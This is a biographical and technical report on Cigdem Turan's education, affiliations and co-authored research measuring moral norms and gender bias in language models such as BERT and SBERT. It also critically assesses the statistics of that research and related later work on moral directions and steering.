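# Cigdem Turan's career and research on moral norms in language models

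## Education, posts and collaborators

Cigdem Turan is an engineer and machine learning researcher who joined the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany in 2018. Turan's doctoral research was on facial expression recognition, which is identifying a person's emotional state from images of the face. At Darmstadt, Turan also began working on language models and on robots that learn from people. Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. In most of the language papers, Turan and several co-authors investigated whether these models learn human judgements of right and wrong from the text.

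### Istanbul and Hong Kong

According to Turan's timeline on the Darmstadt lab's website, Turan studied for a bachelor's degree in electrical and electronics engineering at Bahcesehir University in Istanbul from 2009 to 2013, adding a minor in social psychology in 2011. This combination fits Turan's papers, nearly all of which apply engineering methods to things people do, such as smiling, writing or showing a robot how to behave.

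Turan was already researching faces while in Istanbul. The earliest entry on *Cigdem Turan*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a 2013 conference paper on extracting clips of emotional faces from movies, with Turan as first author and Cigdem Eroglu Erdem among the four co-authors. In 2015, Erdem, Turan and Zafer Aydin published BAUM-2, a multilingual audiovisual database of emotional faces.

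From 2013 to 2018 Turan was a doctoral student under Kin-Man Lam in the Department of Electronic and Information Engineering at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The thesis, *Facial Image Analysis and Its Applications to Facial Expression Recognition*, is dated August 2018 on its title page and 2019 on its cover. Turan gives 2018 as the year of the degree. During the doctorate Turan spent time at the University of Technology, Sydney, with the support of Xiangjian He, who co-wrote two of the six papers listed in the thesis.

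Turan is first author and Lam a co-author of all six. Four concern ways to make a computer better at telling expressions apart. The other two, which Turan wrote with Karl David Neergaard and others, report a behavioural experiment on whether people's faces show that they have understood a sentence. In the thesis, Turan attributed this change of direction to the possible uses of automatic expression analysis in psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience.

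### Darmstadt

In 2018, Turan joined Kristian Kersting's group at Darmstadt as a postdoctoral researcher. Kersting had become Professor for Machine Learning there in 2017 and has been full professor for artificial intelligence and machine learning since 2019. Kersting's main field is statistical relational AI, which combines logic with probability so that a program can reason about things and their relations when the facts are uncertain. This field is not closely related to the study of facial expressions, but Kersting is also a member of the university's Centre for Cognitive Science. The group, now called the Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Lab, includes cognitive scientists and engineers and works closely with roboticists.

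Turan also worked with a second Darmstadt team, IKIDA, a junior research group that the roboticist Dorothea Koert started on 1 October 2020. The name is a German abbreviation for "interactive AI for domain experts and everyday users", and the group aimed to develop learning algorithms that improve through direct contact with the people who use them. According to TU Darmstadt's *New team of young researchers gets to work*, the group had six scientists from machine learning, robotics and cognitive science, and the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded it for four years. Turan is one of six people in the photograph in TU Darmstadt's launch announcement, *IKIDA* (2020). Turan also appears in a picture that TU Darmstadt dates to 29 October 2021, when the team visited its industry partner, Energy Robotics.

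It is unclear whether Turan still works at Darmstadt. In July 2026 the lab's website still gave the dates of Turan's post as "2018 - now", but the profile is undated and may well be several years old. It describes Turan's research interest as facial behaviour analysis, with applications in fields such as cognitive science, and does not mention language models, on which Turan had been publishing since 2019.

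The last dated evidence of the affiliation is a June 2023 preprint, *Gender Bias in BERT*, by Sophie Jentzsch and Turan, which gives Turan's address as the computer science department at TU Darmstadt. Neither dblp, as updated in June 2024, nor the CSAuthors entry *Cigdem Turan*, as of December 2024, lists a later paper. IKIDA also ended in December 2024. Turan is not among the six authors of its final report, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens* (2025), but people who work on a project do not always write its closing report, so this is weak evidence of a departure. None of these records mentions a departure or a later employer. The lab's website still presented Turan as a current member three years after the preprint, but these sources do not otherwise establish where Turan worked after June 2023.

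### Collaborators

Patrick Schramowski, a machine learning researcher in Kersting's group, is Turan's most important co-author on the language work. They share four papers, all about moral norms, and Schramowski is first author of three. Kersting co-authored all four, as did Constantin Rothkopf of Darmstadt's Institute of Psychology and Centre for Cognitive Science. Nico Andersen, from the Leibniz Institute for Research and Information in Education in Frankfurt, joined them for the largest of the studies.

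The first paper in this line of research was by Jentzsch, Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting (2019). *The Moral Choice Machine* introduced a method that scores an action by whether a question about it lies closer to a "yes" or a "no" answer. Turan first appears as an author in this research in December 2019, on *BERT has a Moral Compass*, a preprint by Schramowski, Turan and colleagues that applied the idea to a newer kind of language model.

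Sophie Jentzsch, the first author of the original paper, was then at the Institute of Psychology in Darmstadt. By the end of 2019 she had moved to the German Aerospace Center, which also does software research. Jentzsch and Turan co-authored three papers: the December 2019 preprint, a 2020 journal article and the 2023 study of gender bias, which has no other authors.

Turan shares another three papers, all on robots, with Koert, who came from the university's Intelligent Autonomous Systems Group. Two are from 2021 and one is from 2022. Neergaard, the co-author from the Hong Kong experiments on comprehension, also co-wrote one of the 2021 papers, which directly links Turan's doctoral work to the robot research.

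It is difficult to tell from outside how much of the language research is Turan's own. The journal article *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) lists Schramowski and Turan as corresponding authors, who answer questions about a paper. They have the same role on *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022. When Frontiers published the 2020 article, it quoted both of them in a news piece, *The moral machine* (2020). This suggests that Turan had a leading part in the work, but neither the order of names nor the role of corresponding author shows who had an idea, wrote the code or ran a study.

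### The publication list

dblp has 19 entries for Turan, from 2013 to 2023. Two are preprints of papers that appear elsewhere in the list, and one is a dataset. The remaining 16 papers divide by subject as follows.

| Subject | Papers | Years | Turan as first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 8 | 2013–2015, 2018, 2022 | 7 |
| Language models | 4 | 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023 | 0 |
| Robots | 4 | 2020–2022 | 2 |

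The division is not exact. One of the robot papers, from 2020, presents a robot called Alfie that uses the moral scores from the language research, and another concerns facial expressions on a robot. Turan had submitted the 2022 face paper to the journal by 2018, so it belongs with the work from the Hong Kong years. Apart from that paper, the subjects of Turan's publications change almost completely after the doctorate.

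In computer science, the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work. Turan is first author of nearly all the face research papers and half of the robot papers, but of none of the four language papers, which are the main subject of this report. Turan worked on those as a senior member of a team.

### Language models, embeddings and BERT

To train a language model, a program removes a word from a passage, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right word becomes a little more likely next time. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the training material can run to billions of words. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar and a good deal of general knowledge. It also learns other patterns in the text, including the attitudes of the people who wrote it.

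Turan and the co-authors studied those attitudes through embeddings. An embedding represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, typically several hundred, so that similar meanings lie close together. The list can be read as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Training sets the numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar arrows.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two arrows. For embeddings u and v it is

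cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |u| is the length of the arrow u. The result runs from -1 to 1. Take the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their product sum is 12 + 12 = 24, both arrows have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (-4, 3), which stand at right angles, it is 0, and for (3, 4) and (-3, -4), which point in opposite directions, it is -1. Doubling every number in one of the lists changes nothing, because the length cancels out.

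Embedding methods of the early 2010s, such as word2vec and GloVe, gave each word a single fixed list of numbers. "Kill" therefore had the same numbers in "kill time" as in "kill people", a serious problem for studying moral judgement. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, solved this by computing a new embedding for every word from the sentence around it. BERT learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap, and it was trained on a large collection of books and the English Wikipedia. The larger of its two standard versions has 340 million adjustable parameters and represents each word with a list of 1,024 numbers. In their 2021 study, Schramowski and colleagues used SBERT, a tool that combines the word embeddings into one for the whole sentence.

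BERT's availability also mattered. Few groups can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most fine-tune a public one, training it a little further on a small amount of data for their own task. The fine-tuned model may retain whatever the public one has learned.

Two years before the first Darmstadt paper on morals, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues (2017) showed that embeddings reproduce human stereotypes. They adapted a psychological test that uses people's reaction times when sorting words into categories to measure which ideas they associate, replacing reaction times with cosine similarity. For each word, they calculated its average similarity to one set of words, such as pleasant ones, and subtracted its average similarity to an opposing set. Some associations were harmless, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, but female names were also closer to words about family and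 male names closer to words about careers, as in the human test.

That result concerned fixed word embeddings, and Jentzsch and Turan noted that such tests do not carry over easily to models like BERT. In their 2023 study, they instead fine-tuned seven public models of the BERT family to rate film reviews as positive or negative. They then made two copies of each test review, one with all the gendered words male and one with all of them female, and subtracted the female copy's rating from the male copy's. An unbiased classifier would rate both copies the same. Of the 63 combinations of model, training data and word list they compared, 57 showed a statistically significant difference; 41 of these favoured the male version and 16 the female.

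With up to 25,000 pairs of reviews per classifier, even a very small average difference will be statistically significant, so the count of 57 is a poor measure of how large the bias was. More usefully, Jentzsch and Turan concluded that the bias came mostly from the ready-made public models and not from the film reviews used for fine-tuning. Removing or balancing gendered words in those reviews had no considerable effect, whereas the choice of model did make a difference.

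The moral research began from the same observation about text. If people's writing preserves their prejudices, it should also preserve their ideas of what one ought to do. Jentzsch and colleagues modelled the subtitle of their 2019 paper on the title of Caliskan and colleagues' paper, replacing "human-like biases" with "human-like moral choices". Schramowski and colleagues later argued that it could be welcome for a model to absorb social norms, since this might help to keep its own output within them.

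## Moral judgements measured in text

Jentzsch and colleagues' original paper on the Moral Choice Machine tested the method mostly on single verbs. The 2020 journal article, which Turan co-wrote, applied it to actions in context, such as "kill time". It also retrained the underlying language model on texts from different periods and compared the resulting scores.

According to the article's contribution statement, Turan and Schramowski assembled the texts and retrained the models. With Jentzsch, they ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. The other four authors conceived and designed the study. Retraining the models is therefore Turan's clearest contribution to the article.

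### How the score works

Despite its name, the Moral Choice Machine makes no choices. It is a formula that turns sentence embeddings into a moral score, which the article calls "moral bias". The embeddings come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that represents each sentence as 512 numbers and learned from Wikipedia, news pages, forums and question-and-answer sites. The calculation has four steps:

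1. Put the action into ten questions, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?", "Is it allowed to …?" and "Is it polite to …?"
2. Compute embeddings for each question and for two opposite answers to it, such as "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not".
3. For each question, calculate cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question).
4. Average the ten differences.

In an example with invented numbers, "Should I kill people?" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 to the "yes" answer and 0.56 to the "no" answer, a difference of −0.06. For "Is it okay to kill people?", the similarities are 0.41 and 0.45, a difference of −0.04. The average difference over these two questions is −0.05. A higher score means that the action appears more acceptable in the training text.

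The team used ten questions because the wording affects the answer. Averaging the results, however, blends law, manners and advice into one number. The article describes its subject as deontological ethics, which concerns whether an action is right or wrong in itself, but "Is it polite to …?" is a question about etiquette.

The method also depends on the difference between "yes" and "no", which embeddings capture poorly. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used sentence encoder on the statement "Global warming is real". The encoder rated it slightly more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). Further training on negated and hedged sentences changed these figures to 0.39 and 0.85, so the weakness is at least partly fixable. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues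 also reported trouble with negation in their own system. Negation is still a concern with newer language models, and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses pairs of opposite statements to test how stable their moral verdicts are.

### The test on single verbs

To test the method, Jentzsch and colleagues needed verbs that were clearly acceptable or clearly not. They took about 20,000 verbs from a word2vec model of Google News and scored each one with Caliskan and colleagues' association measure, using lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The 50 highest-scoring verbs, including "smile", "hug" and "picnic", became the "dos", and the 50 lowest, including "murder", "slander" and "torture", became the "don'ts".

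They then scored the same 100 verbs with the Moral Choice Machine. The dos averaged −0.001 and the don'ts −0.037, according to the 2019 preprint. (The 2020 article gives averages roughly ten times larger because it kept figures from the conference paper, which summed the ten differences instead of averaging them.) The boundary between the groups is therefore about −0.02, not zero, so a slightly negative score does not mean that an action is wrong.

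To compare the two sets of scores, the team used Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. For paired numbers x and y with means mx and my, it is

r = Σ(x − mx)(y − my) / √(Σ(x − mx)² · Σ(y − my)²).

The correlation coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. For x = 1, 2, 3 and y = 1, 3, 2, it is 0.5. For the 100 verbs it was 0.73, which the team called a strong correlation.

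That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the test used only the two extremes and left out the thousands of verbs in between. The published t-statistic for the difference between the groups, 10.20, implies that labelling each verb "do" or "don't" would by itself give a correlation of about 0.72. The test therefore shows that the Moral Choice Machine can separate very positive verbs from very negative ones, but it provides almost no evidence about finer distinctions.

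It is also doubtful that the word-level score measures morality. The pleasant list includes "sunrise", "diamond" and "vacation", and the unpleasant one includes "cancer", "accident" and "poverty". The resulting dos include "brunch" and "sightsee", which are enjoyable but not duties, and the don'ts include "suppurate" and "miscount". Seventeen of the 100 verbs were already on the reference lists. The team checked the verbs against AFINN, a dictionary of words rated by emotional tone. Its ratings matched the grouping, but it covered only 43 of the verbs, and a match in emotional tone doesn't show that the score measures morality.

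Both measures in the correlation come from embeddings. The models and their training texts were different, so the agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the two measures could share an error. If both tracked pleasantness, they would agree and still misjudge actions that are pleasant but wrong or unpleasant but right. Only people's own answers can settle this, and Schramowski and colleagues collected some for their 2021 study.

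### Actions in context

The 2020 article's best-known result is a ranking of uses of the verb "kill" from most to least acceptable: "kill time", "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos", "kill" on its own and "kill people". "Kill time" scored 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047, a wider gap than the one between the average do and the average don't. Having a gun to hunt animals also ranked above having one to kill people.

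Other results were plainly wrong, as a selection of the scores shows.

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| greet my friend | 0.036 |
| kill time | 0.009 |
| torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| be vegetarian | −0.046 |
| marry a man | −0.047 |
| kill people | −0.047 |
| eat meat | −0.049 |
| pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| eat animal products | −0.061 |

"Torture prisoners" scored above the average for the "dos". "Eat meat" and "be vegetarian" both scored below the average for the "don'ts", although it is hard to see how both could be wrong. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues pointed out many of these oddities themselves, but could not trace their causes because the encoder's original training data was not public.

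They concluded that the method can rank different contexts for one verb, but that comparisons between unrelated actions are questionable. The first claim seems too generous, because the method ranked "torture prisoners" above "torture people" and "drink beer" above "drink water".

The team also found that adding flattering adjectives raised the formula's score for harming people. "Harm people" scored −0.058 and "harm good people" −0.035. With seven such adjectives, from "good" to "funny", the score rose to 0.019, which would put harming these people among the ten most acceptable actions in the article's list. Most people would think harming good people is at least as bad as harming people in general. This is strong evidence that the score depends partly on the tone of the words rather than the meaning of the sentence.

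### Retraining on books, news and scripture

For the historical comparison, Turan and Schramowski further trained the ready-made encoder separately on each collection of text, for a million steps. One training task was to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. The team then used each retrained model to rank 125 actions, with rank 1 as the most acceptable. The religious collection contained the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and a Buddhist text, and the team combined it with the constitutions of 193 countries.

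| Texts | Sentences | Top-ranked action | Rank of "kill time" | Rank of "kill people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 1510–1699 | 1.4 million | greet my guests | 63 | 75 |
| Books, 1700–1799 | 3.4 million | divorce a rich wife | 79 | 98 |
| Books, 1800–1899 | 231 million | be a good person | 24 | 122 |
| News, 1987 | 107,000 | smile to my friend | 51 | 107 |
| News, 1996–97 | 11.7 million | become a good parent | 76 | 123 |
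| News, 2008–09 | 12.1 million | kill time | 1 | 84 |
| Religious texts and constitutions | 168,000 | marry a rich woman | 16 | 67 |

(The article also gives the dates of the earliest books as 1510–1600.)

Some of the changes seem to reflect real social history. In *The moral machine*, Turan highlighted a shift in the news from marriage and parenthood towards work and school. "Become a good parent" ranked third in 1987 and first in 1996–97, then fell to ninth in 2008–09, when "go to work" and "go to school" ranked second and third. "Go to church" ranked 11th in the religious and constitutional texts.

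In the earliest books, "torture myself" and "torture my friend" ranked second and third, while "go to church" ranked 110th. In the religious and constitutional texts, "be moral" ranked fifth from the bottom, just above "eat meat" and "be a bad person". Reading these rankings as the moral views of an age would be a mistake, and the article gives no margin of error to help separate believable changes from noise.

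The retrained models also ranked actions that their texts never mention. The team checked whether each action and its context occurred together within two consecutive sentences, and for four of the top five actions in the 1987 news, they never did. The verb "divorce" was missing from that collection, yet "divorce my wife" ranked 123rd. "Travel to Germany" ranked second in the religious and constitutional texts but did not appear there. The team noted that scores changed whether or not an action occurred in the texts, and left the explanation to future work. One likely reason is that the encoder kept much of what it had learned from modern text before retraining.

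Later research on a different kind of model supports this suspicion. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned a modern chat model on passages from books of 1905–1914. An automatic dating program placed its output in the right period. But expert readers, asked to pick the one genuine passage out of four, chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation of the past may require a model trained from scratch on period text.

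Language models trained only on historical text now exist. Underwood and colleagues used a small one trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. In the experiment in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), 240 people took part, and talking to a model trained on text from before 1930 weakened their tendency to see the past as more moral than the present. Repeating the Darmstadt comparison with such models would remove the modern starting point, but sources such as a newswire and a library of books would still differ in genre and size.

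### The 2019 BERT preprint

The Frontiers article was published after the preprint *BERT has a Moral Compass* but uses the older Universal Sentence Encoder, because the journal received it on 2 December 2019, the same month the team released the preprint. In the preprint, Schramowski and colleagues replaced that encoder with SBERT and repeated the test on the 100 verbs. The correlation with the word-level score rose from 0.73 to 0.88.

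The test cannot show the "improvements of ethical and moral values of machines" mentioned in the preprint's subtitle. SBERT separated the dos from the don'ts more cleanly, and the published averages and spreads imply that this separation alone would give a correlation of about 0.87. The objections to the original test also apply here.

The preprint's more lasting contribution was a way to score actions without "yes" and "no" answers. The team took 65 atomic actions, mostly bare verbs, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. With SBERT, one axis clearly dominated, running from "welcome" and "smile" at one end to "kill" and "slaughter" at the other. The older encoder had no such axis. The team had deliberately picked many clear dos and don'ts, so the result shows that SBERT distinguishes these groups strongly, but not that the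 same axis would emerge from an arbitrary set of verbs.

Any other phrase gets a score from its position along the axis. "Kill people" scored worst of the phrases tested, while "kill time" was acceptable. But "travel to Germany" scored slightly worse than both "travel to North Korea" and "lie to my husband". The team thought this might be due to historical material in Wikipedia. The approach later became MoralDirection, the main method of the 2021 study.

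### Gender bias in film-review classifiers

Jentzsch and Turan presented their gender study at a workshop in Seattle in July 2022, almost a year before the preprint appeared. The two copies of a review differed only in their gendered words, so any difference in the rating had to come from those words. This makes the study's design tighter than that of the moral studies, whose rankings have no such control.

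Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned each of the seven public models on seven versions of the reviews, which produced 49 trained networks. The versions were the originals, three without certain gendered words, and three with male and female words in balance. Each set of three used the same three word lists: one of five pairs of pronouns, one of 17 pairs of mostly family words, and one of 341 pairs. The study's total of 63 classifiers includes the networks trained on the original reviews three times, once for each list.

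The differences were tiny. Ratings ran from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the average gap between the male and female versions was below 0.005 in 60 of the 63 cases, even excluding reviews whose rating did not change. The largest gap was 0.0137, in favour of the male version. A gap of this size would rarely turn a positive rating into a negative one, though it could matter to a system that ranks large numbers of films by score.

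Even the direction of the bias could depend on the word list. The larger BERT model, fine-tuned on the original reviews, slightly favoured the female versions when only pronouns or family words changed, but the male versions when the full list of words changed. This makes the overall count of classifiers favouring each gender hard to interpret.

The choice of public model had a clearer effect. Ignoring direction, the rating shifts in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, were about half as large as in BERT. Those in ALBERT, another variant, were about twice as large as in BERT. Within each family, ratings usually shifted more in the larger model. Jentzsch and Turan took this to suggest that larger models tend to encode more gender bias.

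Low accuracy is another possible explanation, since a poor classifier may react more to any change of wording. Across the 63 classifiers, larger shifts went with lower accuracy (r = −0.48). The smaller ALBERT model classified only 69% of reviews correctly after training on the originals, against 82% for the smaller BERT model. The study did not test swaps of neutral words in the same reviews, which would have shown how much of the shift had to do with gender.

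## Comparing a model's moral scores with people's answers

The tests on verbs, books and news compared computed scores with each other or with a reader's sense of what was plausible. For their 2021 study, Schramowski and colleagues asked people moral questions and compared their answers with a model's scores. They also used the scores to make another language model's output less abusive.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Turan and Schramowski contributed equally and designed the study with Kersting. Turan and Andersen designed the survey of people's moral judgements, and Turan ran and analysed it. Schramowski carried out the text-generation experiment. The comparison with people is therefore the part of the moral research most clearly attributable to Turan.

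### How MoralDirection works

MoralDirection develops the approach of the 2019 preprint, which scores a phrase by its position on one axis in the model's embeddings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of verbs. The paper's methods section gives the number as 54, but the supplement lists 64: 24 positive ones such as "thank", 24 negative ones such as "murder", and 16 others, such as "eat" and "marry".
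2. Put each verb into the ten questions from the earlier method, compute a BERT sentence embedding for each question, and average the ten.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the averages and keep the first component, a direction m of length 1.
4. Score any phrase with embedding u as u · m, then divide by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", so that results lie between −1 and 1.

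For points x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the first principal component is the direction w of length 1 that maximises

Σ (w · (xᵢ − x̄))².

The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the mean along that direction. Dividing this sum by the points' total squared distance from the mean gives the share of variance that the component explains. For example, the points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a mean of (0, 0). The sum is 16 along the rising diagonal and 4 along the falling one, so the first component is the rising diagonal and explains 16/20, or 80%, of the variance. A new point at (3, 1) would score (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.8, on this component.

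This calculation finds the largest difference among the verbs it is given, without any reference to morality, so the result depends on who chose the verbs and how. With the chosen verbs, the first component explained 25.64% of the variance. Schramowski and colleagues called this "the majority of variance", although it is about a quarter. With three random sets of common verbs, the first component explained 14.73% on average.

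The 2019 preprint left open whether the axis would emerge from an arbitrary set of verbs. The random sets show that it sometimes does. Scores based on two of them correlated moderately with people's answers (r = 0.64 and 0.60), but scores based on the third did not correlate at all (r = −0.01). When the team replaced their dos and don'ts with different ones, the new axis agreed closely with the old (r = 0.92). The method therefore works reliably only when someone chooses clear dos and don'ts, but which ones they choose makes little difference.

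### The two surveys

The first participants were 29 students in Darmstadt, who answered 117 yes/no questions such as "Should I steal money?". Of the questions, 23 were about atomic actions, meaning actions without context, and 82 added context to such an action. The other 12 used "be", "become" and "have", which mean little on their own.

This survey was meant to show whether context changes people's judgements. For each action in context, the team calculated the absolute difference between its share of "yes" answers and the share for the bare verb. These differences were significantly greater than zero (p < 0.001).

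That test was almost certain to find an effect. It used absolute differences, which are never negative, so even random variation in the answers would have counted as an effect. The published test statistic, 2278, is the maximum possible for 67 non-zero differences. The conclusion is still surely right, because about 85% of the students said yes to helping and only about 15% said yes to helping a thief.

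For a broader sample, the team put the same questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded people who failed control questions or almost always gave the same answer, which left 234 of 282 participants. To compare people with the model, they rescaled the share of "yes" answers so that −1 meant everyone said no and 1 meant everyone said yes. The model's scores correlated with people's answers at r = 0.78 for the Darmstadt sample and 0.79 for the online one. A selection of the results shows where people and the model agreed and where they did not.

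| Action | Model | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The model's score for "killing time" was close to people's answers and far from its score for "killing people". Its score for "eating meat" clearly failed to match people's answers. It was the same as the score for stealing, although the students were evenly divided and about 90% of the online participants said yes.

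As with the earlier test on 100 verbs, much of the correlation seems to come from separating good actions from bad ones. The paper prints scores for 26 actions. The correlation between these scores and online participants' answers is about zero for the 11 actions that most participants approved of, and about 0.55 for the 14 that most rejected. This is a small, hand-picked sample with rounded numbers, but Schramowski and colleagues also said that scores within the positive and negative groups were hard to predict.

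The surveys still improve on the earlier tests, because people's answers did not come from embeddings. But they do not fully settle whether the score measures morality, because people's answers, like the model's scores, mix moral judgments with practical advice. For example, nearly everyone said yes to "Should I have savings?", which is a question about prudence.

The team also tested MoralDirection on 966 pairs of statements from a public collection of everyday moral judgements. One pair contrasted shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. The method picked the more acceptable statement 84% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This result is better evidence of sensitivity to context than the correlations are, because the two statements in a pair often differed by only a few words.

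### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, writes by repeatedly picking the next word from a list of likely ones. Schramowski added a filter. Before GPT-2 picked each word, MoralDirection scored the text with each candidate added, and the filter removed candidates that took the score below a threshold. It always left at least five candidates so that GPT-2 could continue.

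The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of 100,000 sentence openings, with ten continuations of each. The Perspective API, an automated tool, rated each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as being rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. For ordinary GPT-2, 9.82% of the openings led to at least one continuation rated above 0.9. That share was 1.17% with the filter's threshold at 0, and about 2.6% with two competing methods.

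The comparison with 9.82% is not quite fair, because that figure came from the creators of the test set, and the Darmstadt team had changed GPT-2's settings so that it chose from a longer list of words. Their own run with those settings and no filter is a better baseline. The paper does not report how many openings led to ratings above 0.9 in that run, but it gives the chance of at least one continuation rated 0.5 or higher.

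| Starting point | GPT-2, original settings | GPT-2, team's settings, no filter | With filter (threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening | 31% | 43% | 7% |
| Toxic opening | 87% | 71% | 31% |
| Non-toxic opening | 47% | 29% | 7% |

The filter clearly worked, but some of the apparent improvement for toxic openings came from the new settings. These alone reduced the figure from 87% to 71%, and the filter then more than halved it.

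Besides removing abuse, a stricter threshold pushed the text towards praise. One opening described someone as "being an", and unfiltered GPT-2 completed it with an insult. The continuations included "employee or contractor" at a threshold of 0, and "angel" and "honest person" at 0.5.

### Describing norms and applying them

Schramowski and colleagues said that their work describes norms found in text, that it does not show that language models understand morality, and that nobody should use the models for moral advice. They also wrote that the goal of putting human values into AI "may not be insurmountable in the long run".

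Some critics doubt that describing norms can be separated from applying them. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023), a survey of 92 papers on morality in language technology, lists the Darmstadt paper among those that set out to describe people's morals but end up judging new cases without arguing why those judgements are right. The objection is strongest against the toxicity filter, because there the score is used to control which words a program may write as well as to describe people's morals.

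It is also unclear whose norms the score describes. The team acknowledged that BERT, which learned from English text, may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures. The people surveyed were also unrepresentative of the world's population. The Darmstadt group consisted of students, and about nine in ten of the online participants lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada. Only five lived in Africa. The bias towards English is common in the field. Of the 33 papers in Vida and colleagues' literature survey that named their language, about three-quarters dealt with English.

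Another objection is that agreement with people's answers does not show that a model reaches them in a similar way. Human morality includes knowing when to break a rule. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents 148 short cases about this. For example, 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip a queue, but only 5% would make an exception for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours. MoralDirection, which was built on verbs alone, handles such reasons poorly. Adding "to defend myself" to "having a gun" made people more accepting in both surveys, but lowered the model's score from −0.4 to −0.7.

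Later models match people's ratings more closely, but the same objection applies to at least some of them. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, reached a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings on 464 moral scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or letters in each of 30 of these scenarios. In one, about a man who cuts off an elder's beard, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while that of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. A model's ratings can therefore correlate highly with people's on familiar examples even when the model fails to register what a sentence means. The experiment doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 would make the same mistake.

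### The method in other languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues tested MoralDirection in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The co-authors included Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting, but not Turan. The team machine-translated the verbs and questions and compared the scores with the answers from the 2021 online survey. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, so the method transferred well.

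This does not mean that the models had learned the norms of five cultures. The survey had no separate data for Arabic or Czech speakers, and its questions were not designed to bring out cultural differences. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the models' results with published answers from people in several countries. The models' results differed between languages, but these differences did not match the differences between countries in people's answers.

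Many errors came from single words. A multilingual model gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72 in English, perhaps because of "like you". Negation also caused errors, as it had in the Darmstadt studies.

The follow-up also qualifies the claim that BERT itself has a moral direction. When Hämmerl and colleagues averaged the word embeddings of an ordinary English model, the scores had no useful correlation with people's answers (r = −0.13). The correlation rose to 0.86 after they trained the model further on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The original model may already have contained the moral information, but this method could not detect it without the extra training.

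### Moral directions in newer models

Newer models have replaced BERT and GPT-2, but researchers still use the idea of a moral direction. They now often test it by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal numbers while it runs and checking whether its answers change. A change is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction can affect what the model does.

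In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, many times the size of BERT. They found a separate direction for each of the five moral foundations. The directions were present before developers trained the models to follow instructions, though some separated the relevant texts only slightly better than chance. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering steadily shifted the answers to a moral questionnaire the expected way.

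Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied six moral foundations in smaller models. The directions for the six foundations were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that a Qwen model has separate directions for questions about rules and questions about consequences. Steering along one of them had about 2.3 times the effect of steering in a random direction.

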